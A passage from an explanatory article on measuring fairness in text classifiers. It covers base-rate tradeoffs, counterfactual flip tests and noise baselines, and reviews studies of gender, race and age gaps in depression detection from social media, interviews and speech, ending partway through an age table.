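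Suppose a developer wants a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.5 for both women and men, with base rates of 10% and 5%. Among 1,000 women, the classifier correctly flags 80, so it must also wrongly flag 80 of the other 900, which is 8.9%. Among 1,000 men, it correctly flags 40 and wrongly flags 40 of the other 950, or 4.2%. The developer can choose which rates to equalize, but the remaining one will then differ:

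| Kept equal | Rate that differs | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall 0.8 and precision 0.5 | False positive rate | 8.9% | 4.2% |
| Recall 0.8 and false positive rate 8.9% | Precision | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Precision 0.5 and false positive rate 4.2% | Recall | 0.38 | 0.80 |

Chouldechova used the equation to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk rating. The company that made COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally precise for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the tool could not be equally precise for both groups without having different error rates for them.

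Depression raises the same problem. *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* cites two American surveys in which depression was 1.89 and 1.86 times as common in women as in men. A classifier with the same recall and precision for both must therefore have a false positive rate about twice as high for women. This difference does not by itself show that the classifier treats women's posts worse, but a gap much larger than the equation predicts needs another explanation.

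The base rates of depression are uncertain. It is unclear how much of the difference between women and men comes from the way surveys measure depression. For race, one of the two surveys found no significant difference, while the other found depression 1.25 times as common among white Americans as among minorities. Auditors who rely on different surveys may therefore disagree about whether a gap is expected or a sign of bias.

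Test data can also hide the problem. That study, like the 2015 competition whose data it reused, had as many control users as depressed ones. On such balanced data, a classifier with a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1 for both women and men has a precision of 0.89 for both. If the base rates are 10% for women and 5% for men, its precision falls to 0.47 for women and 0.30 for men, and its F1 to 0.59 and 0.43. A gap in F1 can therefore come from differences in base rates alone.

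Fake news is more common on some platforms and topics than on others. If 20% of the links on one platform and 2% on another are fake, a classifier with a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.5 on both will wrongly flag 20% of the true links on the first platform and 1.6% on the second. The share of false statements can also differ between groups of speakers. Among the LIAR statements that Chalehchaleh and colleagues used, 43.8% were false where the speaker's original job title was male, such as "Councilman", and 57.3% where it was female. A classifier with a recall and precision of 0.8 for both groups would wrongly flag 16% of the men's true statements and 27% of the women's. However, only 110 statements came with a female title, and PolitiFact's journalists chose which statements to check, so the figures are weak evidence of how often women in politics make false claims.

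### Counterfactual tests

The scores so far depend only on the classifier's verdicts, the true answers and the group labels, so they cannot show whether the classifier reacted to a word such as "she" or to a topic that is more common in texts about women. Counterfactual tests address this by changing only the group cue. The tester swaps a name, pronoun or job title, runs the classifier on both versions, and counts how many verdicts change. Both versions have the same true answer, so the two sets of texts have equal base rates.

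Suppose a tester attributes 1,000 statements first to a congressman and then to a congresswoman. The classifier's verdict changes from true to fake on 60 statements and from fake to true on 40.

- The flip rate is the share of all verdicts that change: (60 + 40) / 1,000 = 10%.
- The directional flip rate counts changes in one direction only: 6% towards fake and 4% towards true.

The 2-point difference between the two directions is also the demographic parity gap. Chalehchaleh and colleagues, who ran this kind of test with LIAR statements, also calculate a conditional flip rate, which divides the number of verdicts that changed in each direction by the number of statements that started with that verdict. If the classifier first called 200 of the congressman's statements fake and 800 true, then 40 / 200 = 20% of the fake verdicts became true, and 60 / 800 = 7.5% of the true verdicts became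 fake.

Counterfactual token fairness measures how much a classifier's score, rather than its final label, changes when one identity term in a text is swapped for another. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) developed it for toxicity classifiers in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*. One such classifier rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" only 2%. If f(x) is the score for a text and f(x′) the score after a swap, the gap for that text is the average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all the swaps. The gap for a dataset is the average over its texts. A classifier meets the standard if no swap changes any score by more than a chosen tolerance.

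Comparing a model's scores can reveal bias that barely shows in its flip rate, the share of verdicts that change when the text is edited. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) had the language model Qwen3-32B decide whether each of 4,472 short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Swapping the person's gender produced a flip rate only 0.7 percentage points higher than rewording the biography did. But changing the person's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 38%. The model was already very sure about most of the biographies, so few verdicts flipped.

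Swapping one identity term for another should sometimes change the classifier's label. Garg and colleagues cite "That's so gay", which is an insult on internet forums, while "That's so straight" is not. Other swaps produce nonsense, such as changing "she" to "he" in "since she gave birth" in a post about depression. Automatic swaps produce many such sentences. In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025) found that their software changed "coming out as female" to "coming out as young" and often broke the rules for Dutch adjectives.

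A swap also leaves the rest of the text unchanged, so a classifier that reacts to dialect, or to topics and opinions more common in one group, can have a flip rate of zero and still perform badly for that group. *Belief-Sim* (2026), a study of language models that simulate how different groups respond to misinformation, warns that low flip rates do not guarantee fairness. The test is least useful for depression posts, where people write "I" and there may be no group cue to swap.

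A classifier can pass a counterfactual test and fail equalized odds, or the reverse. Suppose all the articles about female ministers in a dataset concern health, and all those about male ministers concern defence. A classifier that judges health articles badly, regardless of whom they are about, may make the same predictions when the ministers' genders are swapped, yet have very different error rates for the two groups. Bauer and colleagues found that the measures diverged after they trained a Dutch hate speech classifier on additional sentences with swapped groups. The best version cut the equalized odds gap from 0.53 to 0.11. On short test phrases, the token fairness gap, which they calculated from labels instead of scores, fell from 0.36 to 0.001 for harmless phrases but rose from 0.11 to 0.20 for toxic ones.

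### Separating bias from noise

Large language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get different answers. A flip rate therefore includes changes that have nothing to do with gender or race. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured this variation by giving an AI agent the same 16 invented patients ten times each. Any two runs disagreed on 8.7% of decisions, such as whether to admit a patient. Across six models, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither a model's size nor its maker predicted it.

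Developers can reduce the randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes a model pick its most likely word each time. At zero, three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own computer always repeated their answers, but a model on a company's servers still gave different answers in 2.3% of comparisons. The baseline must come from the same model with the same settings as the test.

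A small flip rate does not prove that there is no bias, because a real effect adds little to it. Suppose a model calls a statement fake with probability p when the speaker is a man and q when the speaker is a woman. If we sample one answer for each speaker, the chance that the two differ is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). If p and q are both 0.3, the verdict flips 42% of the time without any bias. If q is 0.4, it flips 46% of the time. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the expected flip rate is the average of the two same-prompt flip rates, here 42% and 48%, plus the square of the difference between p and q, so a bias of 10 percentage points adds one point to the flip rate.

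The direction of the flips is more informative. If the title has no effect, a change from true to fake is as likely as the reverse, and an exact McNemar test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. For the 60 to 40 split in the invented test above, that probability is about 6%, so the evidence for bias is suggestive at best. The test can also miss a bias that goes against women on some statements and against men on others.

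Published results show how much the noise baseline matters. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), which tested models that rate call centre workers, found similar flip rates for Claude 3.5 Haiku (10.57%) and DeepSeek-R1 (10.88%). But on identical inputs, Claude 3.5 Haiku never changed its answer, while DeepSeek-R1 did so 9% of the time, so most of DeepSeek-R1's flips may be noise. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) reports demographic flip rates that average 2.2%, below a noise baseline of 5%. Its conclusion that safeguards against demographic bias are broadly effective does not follow, since a flip rate below the baseline can still hide a bias in one direction. Chalehchaleh and colleagues ran each model five times but report no flip rate for identical prompts, so noise may account for some of the flips they found.

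Some models change their answers after any change of wording, so repeating the same prompt is not always an adequate baseline for measuring bias. Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers, compared with 14.1% when they reworded a sentence and left the gender alone. In a separate experiment on medical advice, 14 of 24 comparisons showed differences larger than the noise from repeated prompts, but 12 of those 14 could not be distinguished from the effect of rewording. The rewording has to be about as extensive as the swap, because larger changes can flip more answers. For one question, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the paraphrased share of the text grew from 5% to 60%. Rewording can also alter the meaning by accident, which makes the baseline too high and a real bias harder to detect.

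*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a more careful design. It uses two names for each group, so that a quirk of one name is not mistaken for a group effect, and the same random seed for both prompts in a pair. It reports how much the models' answers vary when a prompt is repeated, and the smallest effect the test could have detected. It also sets equivalence margins, which define how small a difference must be to count as negligible. A test needs such a margin to support a claim that there is no meaningful bias.

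### When group labels are missing

When researchers infer missing group labels, they get some of them wrong. *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* used models to infer race and gender from the words in people's tweets. The race model, which chose among four groups, was right for 82.3% of people, and the gender model was right for 83.3%.

Random mistakes of this kind make a gap look smaller than it is, because each inferred group contains some members of the other. Suppose there are as many depressed women as depressed men, that a share a of the gender guesses is right, and that the wrong guesses have nothing to do with whether the classifier finds a person. Then:

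measured gap = (2a − 1) × true gap

At 82% accuracy, 2a − 1 is 0.64, so a true recall gap of 20 points is measured as 12.8 points. Unequal groups can shrink the measured gap further, to about 12 points in the example at the start of this section, with 100 depressed women and 50 depressed men. Dividing the measured gap by 0.64 recovers the true one if the groups are equal and the accuracy figure is right, but accuracy is often lower on new data than on the data researchers used to test the model.

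If a gender model's mistakes are not random, they can enlarge a measured performance gap or even create one. Women in the study's data generally used more first-person pronouns than men, and these pronouns are a common sign of depression. A gender model may therefore misclassify a depressed man who often writes "I" as a woman. The depressed men left in the male group would be those whose language is less typical of depression, and the depression classifier would be more likely to miss them.

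To check for such problems, the study compared three ways to assign people to groups. The first kept only users whose group the model predicted with more than 95% confidence, the second inferred group and depression from separate halves of each person's tweets, and the third used names. The depression classifiers performed similarly under all three. But the main results come from the 95% rule, which drops the people whose writing is least typical of their inferred group. These may be the people for whom a classifier works worst. The labels also allowed only two genders and left out multiracial people.

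### Small groups

Even with perfect labels, a group may be too small for a reliable score. The interviews that Junias and colleagues used include only three Hispanic participants with depression, so recall for this group can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Their fine-tuned model found none of the three before they adjusted it for fairness, and they report a recall of 0.0000 ± 0.0000. The ± describes how much the score varied between rounds of testing. If these three people are a random sample of depressed Hispanic people, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 0% to 71%.

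The table gives approximate margins of error for a true recall of 0.7. The margins are wider for a gap between two groups because both groups' scores are uncertain.

| Positive cases in each group | 95% margin for one group's recall | 95% margin for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ± 18 points | ± 25 points |
| 100 | ± 9 points | ± 13 points |
| 400 | ± 4.5 points | ± 6 points |

In the invented example, the 20-point gap in recall has an interval of about 4 to 36 points, although the classifier processed posts from 2,000 people. The uncertainty in recall depends on the number of positive cases, and only 150 people were depressed.

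Some published intervals don't measure how much a result would vary with a different sample of people. *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* trained its classifiers on 100 random resamples of the data and reports an F1 of 0.77 ± 0.005 for white women in a dataset of 950 users. That interval is too narrow to reflect the uncertainty from a group of only a few hundred women. It probably describes the uncertainty in the average over the resamples, which shrinks with more resamples. Junias and colleagues tested for significant differences between women and men across 20 trials of the same prompt. The trials reused the same participants, so a significant result shows that the gap is stable for these people but not whether it would appear in others.

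Small groups also distort the worst-group score. If a classifier has a true recall of 0.7 in each of ten groups with 20 positive cases, the lowest measured score will average about 0.54 purely by chance. The more groups a study compares, the more gaps will appear by chance. Yang and colleagues ran 120 tests in one experiment and used a stricter threshold than the usual 5%, because at 5% about six tests would look significant even if no real differences existed.

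Comparing fewer groups has its own cost, because scores by gender and by race can both look fair while a combination of the two does badly. Suppose there are 50 depressed people in each of these groups:

| Recall | White | Black | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Men | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| All | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A classifier can show no gap between genders or between races and still miss twice as many Black women as white women. Detecting this requires separate scores for each combination of gender and race, known as intersectional groups, which are smaller than groups defined by gender or race alone. *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* reports such scores, but it had to merge Asian, Black and Hispanic users into one category because there were so few of them. One of its training sets contained no Hispanic men. Merging narrows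 the confidence intervals but can hide the fact that a classifier works for one merged group and fails for another.

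## Gender and race in depression detection

In 2021, Carlos Aguirre, Keith Harrigian and Mark Dredze measured how well depression classifiers perform for different genders and races, which they said nobody had done before. Their paper, *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media*, reports that a classifier could work well for white users and fail for some users of colour, and that adding or rebalancing data only partly helped. One possible reason, according to a 2024 study of Facebook users, is that some words that signal depression in white Americans may not signal it in Black Americans.

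### Who was in the Twitter data

Aguirre and colleagues used two collections of tweets by people who had said publicly that they had been diagnosed with depression, each with an equal number of control users. The first, CLPsych, came from a 2015 competition, and they cut it to 950 users by dropping anyone with fewer than 100 tweets. The second, Multitask, has 2,800 users, who were found in the same way.

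Nobody had measured how common depression is among Twitter users of each race and gender, so the researchers estimated it. They started with the demographics of American Twitter users, about half of whom are women and 60% of whom are white, and adjusted them using depression rates from two national surveys, one by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and one called NESARC. For instance, if women are 1.89 times as likely as men to be depressed, they should make up about 65% of the depressed users in a representative dataset.

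Women and white users were over-represented in both datasets even after this adjustment. Hispanic users fell furthest short of the estimate, and the CLPsych training set contained no Hispanic men at all. Multitask is three times as large, but its shortage of minority users was worse.

These findings depend on how the researchers inferred each person's race and gender. When they inferred these from the names of 622 CLPsych users instead of the words in their tweets, Black users and men became over-represented, and white users and women under-represented. Only the shortage of Hispanic users appeared with every method. The researchers also could not tell which users lived in the United States, so the American benchmark may not suit all of them.

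### Scores by group

The classifier was a logistic regression, a model that gives each feature of a text a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability of depression. It used four kinds of features:

- word counts, weighted so that words rare in other users' tweets count for more;
- word embeddings, which represent a word's meaning as a list of 200 numbers, averaged over everything a user wrote;
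- LIWC, a dictionary that sorts English words into categories such as anger, anxiety and first-person pronouns;
- 50 topics, which are groups of words that an algorithm finds occurring together.

The table gives the average F1 for each group. "Of colour" here means Asian, Black or Hispanic.

| | CLPsych | Multitask |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Women of colour | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| White men | 0.74 | 0.83 |
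| Men of colour | 0.76 | 0.45 |

White women and white men got similar scores, so gender alone made little difference. Race alone does not explain the pattern either. In CLPsych, the classifier did badly on women of colour but about as well on men of colour as on white users. In Multitask, it did badly on men of colour and best on women of colour. Aguirre and colleagues conclude that the classifiers perform worse on people of colour in general, a broader claim than the table supports. The reversal between datasets suggests that the small size of these groups had a lot to do with the results.

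The low scores are also hard to interpret because F1 depends on the share of a group that is depressed. The makers of the datasets matched controls to depressed users by age and gender but not by race, so that share need not be half in every group. In a group where it is half, a program that flagged everyone as depressed would have an F1 of 0.67. It would score 0.41 in a group where about 26% are depressed. The classifier's score of 0.41 for women of colour in CLPsych therefore means either that it did worse than flagging everyone, or that fewer than about 26% of them were depressed and part of the gap is a base rate effect.

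Base rates cannot account for all of it. The researchers also compared error rates, which do not depend on the share of depressed people, and on their equalized odds measure the groups differed by an average of 0.21 in CLPsych and 0.13 in Multitask. (Noise in small groups inflates these averages too.)

No single kind of feature was responsible for the gaps between groups. When the researchers trained separate CLPsych classifiers on each kind, women of colour always had the lowest F1 of the four groups, between 0.41 and 0.47. The LIWC categories gave the smallest gaps, but they lowered F1 from 0.77 to 0.68 for white women and from 0.76 to 0.55 for men of colour.

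### More data and balanced data

The classifier may have been trained on too few users of colour. To test this, Aguirre and colleagues trained 25 classifiers on equal numbers of users from each group, then repeated this with progressively more users. When a small group ran out, they kept adding users from the larger ones.

Scores rose for every group as the data grew. Those for users of colour kept rising even after the training set included everyone available from their group, so the classifier must have learned something from white users' tweets that also applied to them. But error rates were still higher for users of colour when the groups were equally represented. The curves do not rule out that a much larger dataset would narrow the gap.

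The researchers then rebalanced Multitask in three ways. Two versions matched the make-up that the surveys implied, and one had equal numbers from all four groups.

| F1 | Full data | Matched to NESARC | Matched to CDC | Equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Women of colour | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| White men | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Men of colour | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

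With equal groups, the score for men of colour rose by only 0.03, within its margin of error, while the other three scores fell by 0.09 to 0.15. The gap between white men and men of colour shrank from 0.38 to 0.20, but mostly because results for white men got worse, an effect known as levelling down.

Matching the data to the surveys raised scores for men of colour by 0.09 to 0.11, more than the equal split did, and lowered the other groups' scores less. It was the better choice by the worst-group score. The researchers still singled out the equal split for its fairness because it had the smallest gaps on both of their measures, though the equalized odds gap only fell from 0.13 to 0.12. Balancing probably also meant discarding users from the larger groups, and a smaller training set would lower scores by itself.

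### What the classifiers picked up

Earlier work on these datasets had found that depressed users write more first-person pronouns, more swear words, and more words for negative emotion, anger and anxiety. Aguirre and colleagues checked each link within each group and found most of them mainly among white users. In CLPsych, depressed users of colour used no more first-person pronouns than controls. In Multitask, the pronoun link was missing only for men of colour, the group with the lowest F1 there. Negative emotion words separated depressed users from controls only among white men in CLPsych and only among white users in Multitask. Anxiety words were the most consistent marker, separating depressed users from controls in all four groups in Multitask. Some of the missing links may exist but be too small to detect in so few people.

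In a follow-up, *Qualitative Analysis of Depression Models by Demographics*, Aguirre and Dredze (2021) sorted the tweets into topics to see what the classifiers might be relying on. Depressed users wrote more about mental health, but also more about the boy bands One Direction and 5 Seconds of Summer. The band mentions reflect who was tweeting in those years more than they reflect depression, so a classifier that associates them with depression has learned a shortcut.

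Such shortcuts harmed some groups more than others. Among men of colour in Multitask, 95% of the talk about One Direction came from misclassified users, compared with 2% to 16% in the other groups. In CLPsych, one topic was made up of African American Vernacular English. Among women of colour, 58% of that talk came from misclassified users, compared with 25% among white women. Aguirre and Dredze suggest that the classifier was oversensitive to this dialect because the data had too few examples of it. That is plausible, but the classifier made many errors on women of colour whatever they wrote about, so dialect alone cannot explain the 58%.

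The depressed men of colour in Multitask stood out for topics such as boy bands, weight and body image, and teenage pop culture, rather than mental health. Aguirre and Dredze take this as a sign that the group, the smallest in the dataset, was unrepresentative. The gender model may also have labelled some young women as men. The race labels look noisy too, since Arabic and African American Vernacular English appeared among users labelled as white women.

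Labelling errors do the most damage in small groups. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are men of colour. If the software recognises 82 of them but also puts 5% of the other 900 users in the group, then 45 of the 127 people it labels as men of colour, about 35%, are mislabelled. The researchers kept only labels with over 95% confidence to limit such errors, but they had no stated race or gender to check the labels against.

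### The Facebook study

Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, avoided guessed labels by recruiting Americans who stated their race, filled in the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire and shared their Facebook posts. After removing people with fewer than 300 words, they matched Black and white participants by age and gender, which left 434 of each. The median amount of text was similar, at about 12,600 words for Black participants and 14,300 for white ones. Three-quarters of the participants were women, and the average PHQ-9 score was 7.4 out of 27, which counts as mild.

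Rai and colleagues found that, across their whole sample, people with higher depression scores used "I", "me" and "my" more often, as in earlier research. When they separated the sample by race, this held only for white participants. Black participants used these words more than white participants overall, but those with higher depression scores did not use them more often. The researchers checked whether Black participants' use of "I" varied too little to show a link with depression, and found that the variation was similar in both groups.

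They also examined 23 topics of negative emotion that rose with depression in the full sample. For five of them, including self-criticism, worthlessness and despair, the link held only among white participants. For the other 18, the link did not differ significantly by race. Some of the best-known signs of depression were therefore missing from Black users' posts, but the results do not show that those posts contain no signs of it.

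The researchers trained one model on white participants and another on Black participants, then tested each on new participants from both groups. The models were ridge regressions, which predict a number (here the PHQ-9 depression score) from a weighted sum of features while keeping the weights small. One version used short word sequences, LIWC categories and 2,000 topics as features, and the other used BERT embeddings. The results are correlations (r) between predicted and actual PHQ-9 scores, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

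| Features | Trained on | Tested on white users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, categories and topics | White users | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Words, categories and topics | Black users | 0.204 | 0.126 |
| BERT | White users | 0.347 | 0.104 |
| BERT | Black users | 0.161 | 0.058 |

In the best case, the predictions capture 15% of the variation in depression scores for white users and under 2% for Black users, as measured by the squared correlation. Training on Black users instead of white ones did not improve the predictions for Black users (a correlation of 0.126 against 0.132).

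In *Large language models for depression prediction*, a letter replying to the study, Wang (2024) pointed out that the model trained on Black users did better on white users (0.204) than on Black users (0.126), although models normally do best on the kind of data they were trained on. Wang also argued that the study cast doubt on its results by leaving out the sizes of the training and test sets.

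The published p-values are consistent with tests on all 434 people in each group. With groups that size, a difference between 0.204 and 0.126 would arise by chance about a quarter of the time, so the odd result may not be real. The difference between 0.392 and 0.132 is far too large to be due to chance. Even if the odd result is real, it isn't necessarily an error, because the model may have picked up a few signs that both groups share but that correlate more strongly with depression in white users' posts.

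### Why the posts of Black users predicted so little

The most hopeful explanation is that the models had too little data. Rai told Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, that models may need more examples to learn the patterns of depression in Black people than in white people. The learning curves from Twitter support this, since performance for users of colour kept improving as the data grew. The Facebook study had as many Black participants as white ones, so its poor results for Black users cannot be due to their being outnumbered. But the researchers did not try a larger sample, so the study cannot show that more data would not help.

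The two studies also tested classifiers on different kinds of depressed people. Those in the Twitter data had all publicly announced a diagnosis, whereas the Facebook sample included people who had never mentioned depression online. More data may help a classifier find people who announce a diagnosis but do much less for finding those who never mention depression. This could also be why a Twitter classifier reached an F1 of 0.91 for women of colour in Multitask, although that group includes Asian and Hispanic women and the Facebook study had no women from either group.

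Another possibility is that the signs exist but the models could not detect them. Rai and colleagues mention that signs might appear in other categories of words, tone of voice or speaking rate. Wang objected that they had not fine-tuned BERT, which usually works better than using its embeddings unchanged. De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, added that BERT was trained only on books and Wikipedia, while newer models were trained on far more text, probably including more by Black writers. Both letters make a fair case against the suggestion that depression "may not manifest in language for Black individuals". But the same weak models found signs in white users' posts, so a better model would have to improve much more for Black users than for white users to close the gap.

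De Freitas's main objection is that Facebook is a public setting. Many people consider mental illness a taboo subject, and Black people who also face racism may keep such feelings for private conversations. Rai has also named stigma as a possible cause. Other research supports the idea that the setting matters, though not for race. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features* reports that young adults' language reflected depressive symptoms when they told stories about bad events but not about good ones. *Fabla*, a 2025 study of 73 people, found that use of first-person pronouns rose with depression in spoken diaries (r = 0.31) but not in typed ones. That result was not significant after correction for the study's 36 comparisons, so it is only tentative.

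In *Language use on Twitter reflects social structure and social disparities*, Mayor and Bietti analyzed about 30 million tweets and found that the language of depression was more common in American counties with larger ethnic minorities. If stigma silenced Black users, tweets from those counties should contain fewer signs of depression. The finding is only weak evidence against the stigma explanation, because county averages do not show who wrote the tweets or whether those people were depressed.

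The questionnaire could also be at fault. Ryan Boyd, a psychologist not involved in the study, told Gupta in *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people's Facebook posts* that standard depression questionnaires may work poorly for some populations, such as Black men. If the scores are wrong, no model can predict them from language. In response, Rai and colleagues cite two studies in which the PHQ-9 measured depression in the same way across races. Men also made up only about a quarter of their sample, so a questionnaire that worked poorly only for Black men would not explain the whole result.

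The concern extends beyond the PHQ-9. *Using Open-Ended Stressor Responses to Predict Depressive Symptoms across Demographics* (2022) found that written answers about sources of stress did not predict depressive symptoms equally well across genders and races. It proposes that future work consider separate cut-off scores for each group on the QIDS-SR16, the questionnaire it used.

Noisy race labels can explain some of the Twitter results but none of the Facebook ones, because the Facebook participants reported their own race. That makes the agreement on pronouns more convincing, although the two studies measured slightly different things. Aguirre and colleagues counted "I" and "we" together. In the Facebook sample, "I" became more frequent with depression and "we" less frequent, so a combined count would obscure the link between depression and "I".

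### Women and men

Results for gender are mixed. In the Twitter data, F1 was almost the same for white men and white women, but two other studies found that depression classifiers did better for men.

Sherman, Harrigian and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Gender*, used Reddit, where people who post in the forums r/AskMen and r/AskWomen can tag themselves with their gender. They counted a user as depressed if that person had posted in r/depression during 2019, then removed those posts and words that disclose a disorder. They trained one classifier on men and one on women:

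| Trained on | Tested on men | Tested on women |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.770 | 0.702 |
| Women | 0.758 | 0.707 |

The classifier trained on women did about as well on men as the one trained on men. Similarly, changing the race of the training group made little difference to Black users on Facebook. Both gender-trained classifiers tended to flag too many women. Depressed users made up nearly the same share of the men and the women, so base rates do not explain the gap. But each test set had only about 300 users, so a gap of 5 to 7 points could be due to chance. The labels may also be less reliable for one gender, for instance if women post in r/depression about a relative more often than men do.

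Many words affected both classifiers' predictions in the same way. "Feel", "sleep", "alone" and "I" were signs of depression in both men and women, while "wedding" and "fun" were signs of its absence. Other words had opposite effects for men and women. "My mum" was a sign of depression in men and of its absence in women, while "my son" and "gay" were signs of depression in women and of its absence in men. A single classifier has to give each of these words one weight, which will be wrong for at least one gender. Sherman and colleagues suggest explanations, such as differences in family relationships, but did not test them.

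*Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) compared the emotion labels, such as sad or angry, that classifiers gave to more than a million posts with the labels the writers gave their own posts. Error rates were consistently higher for texts by men across 414 combinations of model and emotion, including those that used large language models. Any depression classifier that uses such emotion scores could have the same problem.

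### Large language models and clinical diagnoses

*When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026) used better labels than any of the social media studies because trained clinicians diagnosed its 555 participants in structured interviews. In a separate interview, participants talked about stressful experiences. Five large language models then read the transcripts of these conversations, without any training examples, and answered yes or no for each disorder. The table shows the models' accuracy for depression.

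| Model | Men | Women | White | Non-white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

All five models were more accurate for men, by 5 to 17 percentage points, but they may not have judged men better. Only 81 participants had depression, so a model that flagged nobody would have an accuracy of 0.85, which only GPT-4.1 Mini reached. If depression was 1.9 times as common among the women in this sample as among the men, as it is in American surveys, flagging nobody would score 0.90 for men and 0.81 for women, almost exactly GPT-4.1 Mini's results. Recall and false positive rates for each sex would show whether the models judged men better.

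Zhu and colleagues describe the differences by race as modest and inconsistent. That description fits the disorders taken together, but for depression every model was 3 to 8 points less accurate for non-white participants. For anxiety, four of the five models were 8 to 15 points less accurate for non-white participants, and GPT-4.1 Mini was equally accurate for both groups. For post-traumatic stress disorder, the gap was at most 4 points. The study had only about 120 non-white participants, and the researchers merged them into one group, so the results cannot confirm or refute the Facebook finding about Black users.

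The errors suggest one way a gap could arise. When GPT-4.1 Mini missed someone with an anxiety disorder, its explanation often listed the symptoms but also mentioned that the person was coping well or had support. If signs of coping led the model to miss these cases, it would more often miss people from groups that tend to emphasize how well they are coping, even when their symptoms are the same. The researchers did not check whether this happened more often for some groups, and a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its decision.

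Dialect may also introduce bias. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) had 19 models rate matched sentences in African American Vernacular English and Standard American English. All 19 rated the African American version as angrier, and 18 rated it as more toxic. Törnberg did not test depression detection, but a model that overestimates anger in a dialect may misclassify a depressed person's complaint as hostility.

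Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025) reached a more reassuring result in *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*. They tested a commercial model on 2,007 telephone calls between members of American health plans and their case managers, after removing the part of each call in which the case manager went through the questionnaire. On the 671 calls they had held back, agreement between predicted and actual severity was 0.54, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It stayed between 0.44 and 0.61 across age groups, sexes and levels of social vulnerability.

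This suggests that a model can work about equally well for women and men when it learns from long, private conversations. However, the model used voice audio as well as transcripts, so the result may not hold for text alone. The call records did not include race. Several of the researchers worked for the company that makes the model.

### Anxiety in children and suicide risk

The smaller body of research on other conditions has found similar gaps. *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias* (2025) reports that models for detecting anxiety in children's clinical records missed a larger share of true cases in the racial group it treats as less privileged, by an average of 5 percentage points. These records come from children already receiving medical care, so the public nature of social media cannot explain this gap.

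*HALF* (2025) describes a counterfactual test of how large language models assess suicide risk. A language model first removes explicit clues to the author's identity, such as pronouns, ages and countries, from each social media post. The testers then produce 18 versions of the post, one for each combination of gender, ethnicity and age group, and check whether the verdict changes. This can expose a model that treats a stated identity as evidence for or against suicide risk. But like other counterfactual tests, it cannot detect the kind of failure that the Facebook study found, in which people from different groups express the same condition differently.

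## Age, language and culture in mental health detection

A classifier trained mainly on younger people did worse on people over 65. Classifiers trained on existing English Twitter datasets did worse on users in poorer countries, even though those users wrote mainly in English. Results by language are harder to interpret because researchers have usually tested each language on a different dataset.

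### Older and younger speakers

Puspo and colleagues point out that many platforms attract mainly teenagers and young adults, so social media datasets probably contain few older people. Users seldom state their age, so the exact number is unknown.

Age bias in language software first appeared as a disadvantage for younger writers. In 2015, Dirk Hovy and Anders Søgaard found that programs trained on newspaper articles to label each word as a noun, verb and so on were more accurate on online reviews by older writers than on those by younger ones. Depression classifiers usually learn from social media, so age bias is now more likely to disadvantage older people.

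In *Cross-Demographic Portability of Deep NLP-Based Depression Models*, Rutowski, Shriberg and colleagues (2024) tested whether a depression classifier trained on a younger group also works on an older one. The researchers work for Ellipsis Health, a company that collects speech through an app. They trained the classifier on transcripts of about 12,900 sessions in which people with an average age of 30 talked about topics such as their home life. They then tested it on 3,078 new speakers from the same collection and on 687 sessions with 161 patients from a mostly older group in a retirement community.

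They measured performance with AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen depressed person a higher score than a randomly chosen person without depression. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

| Age | Sessions, general collection | AUC | Sessions, senior collection | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–25 | 853 | 0.829 | 12 | 1.000 |
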